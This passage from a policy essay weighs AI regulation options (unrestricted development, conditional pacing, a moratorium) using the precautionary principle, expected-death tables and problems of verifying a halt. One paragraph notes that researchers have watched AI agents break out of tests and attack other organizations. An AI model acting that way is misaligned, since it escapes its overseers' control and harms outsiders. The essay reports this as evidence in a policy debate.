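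How often this goes wrong depends on how well tests can tell dangerous technology from safe technology. Statisticians measure that ability with *d*′, the gap between the average test results of the two kinds divided by the spread of results within each kind. If the results follow bell curves with equal spread, the regulator's decisions come out as follows.

| Quality of the test (*d*′) | Chance of restricting a dangerous technology | Chance of restricting a safe one |
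|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 2 | 99% | 58% |
| 3 | 99% | 24% |

With the poorest test, the regulator restricts the technology almost regardless of the result, so there is no point in waiting for the test before restricting it. The Rio Declaration also recommends against such delay. If a missed danger would cost only $100 billion, *T* rises to 90, and a regulator with the same poor test should permit the technology almost regardless of the result. This is a weak innovation principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay a useful product.

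A government can follow both weak principles without contradiction, because they apply the same calculation to technologies with different consequences. In intermediate cases, it should watch and wait for better evidence. The strong versions of the two principles do conflict, since each in effect treats one kind of mistake as infinitely bad.

The calculation can also include countervailing risks. If the restriction did $20 trillion of damage whether or not the technology was dangerous, a needless restriction would cost $21 trillion and catching a real danger would save only $80 trillion. *T* would then be about 2.4, and the regulator should wait for evidence that points toward danger. The side effects that paralyze the strong version of the principle only raise the standard of evidence for restricting the technology under this approach.

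Better testing also shrinks the evidence dilemma. In the table, a better test prevents most of the needless restrictions while still catching nearly every danger. This supports Amodei's case for evaluators, and perhaps his view that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. But when people think the science is worthless, *d*′ is effectively zero, and they fall back on their own estimates of how harmful each kind of error would be. Some will then demand a ban and others complete freedom, though both groups reason in the same way.

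This method is hard to apply to advanced AI mainly because someone has to estimate how bad each error would be. That is possible for a particular use. For example, Britain's medicines regulator, which has run supervised trials of AI medical devices since 2024, can list what might go wrong with a device that reads scans. But the uses of a general-purpose model are open-ended, so nobody can list them or estimate how bad the errors would be. The method explains why weak precaution and weak support for innovation are compatible, but it doesn't tell a government what to do about superintelligence.

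### Three options under four rules

The rules discussed so far can still give different answers about the same choice. Suppose governments can leave development unrestricted, with a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. They can instead adopt conditional pacing, which delays AI's benefits by two years and cuts the risk to 5 percent. Or they can agree on a moratorium, which delays the benefits by 20 years and leaves a total risk of 2 percent from secret projects, disasters that AI might have prevented, and the eventual launch.

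These figures are invented but have some basis. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The strong version forbids all three options, since each carries a plausible risk of extinction. Someone who supports a moratorium only because the strong version forbids developing AI therefore cannot answer Sunstein's objection. But the objection alone gives opponents of a moratorium no argument for unrestricted development, because the strong version forbids that too.

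The precautionary principle that Taleb and colleagues limit to risks of ruin avoids paralysis here. It forbids both unrestricted development and pacing, because a 5 percent chance of extinction is far from the near-certainty of safety it requires. It permits the moratorium, after which any launch would have to pass the same test. This result depends on there being no comparable evidence that abstaining from AI could also bring ruin.

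The evidence that advanced AI could cause ruin is currently stronger than the evidence that a moratorium could. Researchers have watched AI agents break out of tests and attack other organizations, although no system has come close to killing everyone. Nobody has identified a specific threat of ruin that only advanced AI could avert. If scientists did find one, such as an engineered disease that nothing else could stop, the principle would forbid both advanced AI and the moratorium, and the paralysis would return. For someone like McGinnis, who thinks the evidence for extinction by AI is also too speculative to count, the principle would forbid neither.

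Steel's consistency test is less conclusive. Under the version he favors, unrestricted development fails if the danger from AI is plausible, and a precaution passes if it could not plausibly cause a catastrophe itself. Pacing could pass, much as his carbon tax does even though emissions continue, provided that it really restricts development and no rival overtakes the companies that slow down.

Whether a moratorium satisfies a strong precautionary principle depends partly on how it is enforced. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, countries would first use diplomacy and sanctions against anyone building superintelligence, but could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. If the offender had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centers could start a nuclear war, a plausible catastrophe. A treaty that ruled out attacks on nuclear powers would be more likely to satisfy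 the principle but easier to defy. The moratorium would also violate the principle if officials counted the deaths during a 20-year delay as a catastrophe.

An expected-value estimate can favor any of the three options. For each one, the table adds the expected deaths from extinction, in a world of 8 billion people, to the deaths that AI could have prevented during the delay. The middle column of results assumes that AI would prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million deaths a year. The last column divides each chance of extinction by ten, to 1, 0.5 and 0.2 percent.

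| Option | AI would prevent all deaths | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | AI would prevent all deaths, but extinction is ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 800 million | 800 million | **80 million** |
| Conditional pacing | **524 million** | 412 million | 164 million |
| Moratorium | 1.4 billion | **284 million** | 1.3 billion |

With the original chances of extinction, the moratorium beats pacing only if AI would save fewer than about 13 million lives a year. These totals count a 90-year-old's death the same as a child's and leave out future generations. Including future generations would favor the moratorium, for the reason Bostrom gave in *Astronomical Waste*. An official who distrusts all these probabilities can learn little from the table beyond which numbers are worth arguing about.

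### Can a halt end early?

The moratorium does badly in the first column because it lasts 20 years whatever people learn in the meantime. Suppose governments could end it after five years because safety research had already brought the total risk down to 2 percent. The expected deaths would then be 160 million from extinction risk and 310 million from the delay, a total of 470 million, which is fewer than under pacing.

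One good argument for a halt is that it is easier to reverse than the creation of a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues rely on this argument when they say that leaders who prepare for a long halt could still choose a shorter one. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough. Their conditions for lifting the ban, including a record of success lasting years and a scientific consensus, would make an early end unlikely.

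Delay also has irreversible effects. People may die waiting for a cure, and a government that has acquired the power to monitor researchers may not give it up. But Scher and colleagues warn that the chance to impose a halt may also disappear, because chips keep spreading and governments may start building secret facilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

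### Can anyone verify it?

A moratorium also needs to stop nearly everyone. In the middle column of the table, it beats pacing only if the total chance of extinction stays below about 3.6 percent, so cheating that raised the chance from 2 percent to 4 would make pacing the better choice. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without worldwide enforcement, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

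Their case that inspectors could enforce a halt rests mostly on hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. The treaty would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

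Software is much harder to control. If training methods kept improving at the rate behind the sudden-jump argument, in a little over four years a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would achieve what now takes 10<sup>24</sup>, and dangerous work could eventually move to ordinary computers that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. But checking what researchers think about is harder than counting machines, and one discovery can overturn the calculation. The transformer, the design behind current language models, provided about two years' worth of progress by itself.

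Pacing also has a verification problem, but a smaller one, because evaluators can start with companies that have agreed to let them in. thezvi complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right about companies that volunteered, governments guarding military secrets would probably let foreign inspectors see even less.
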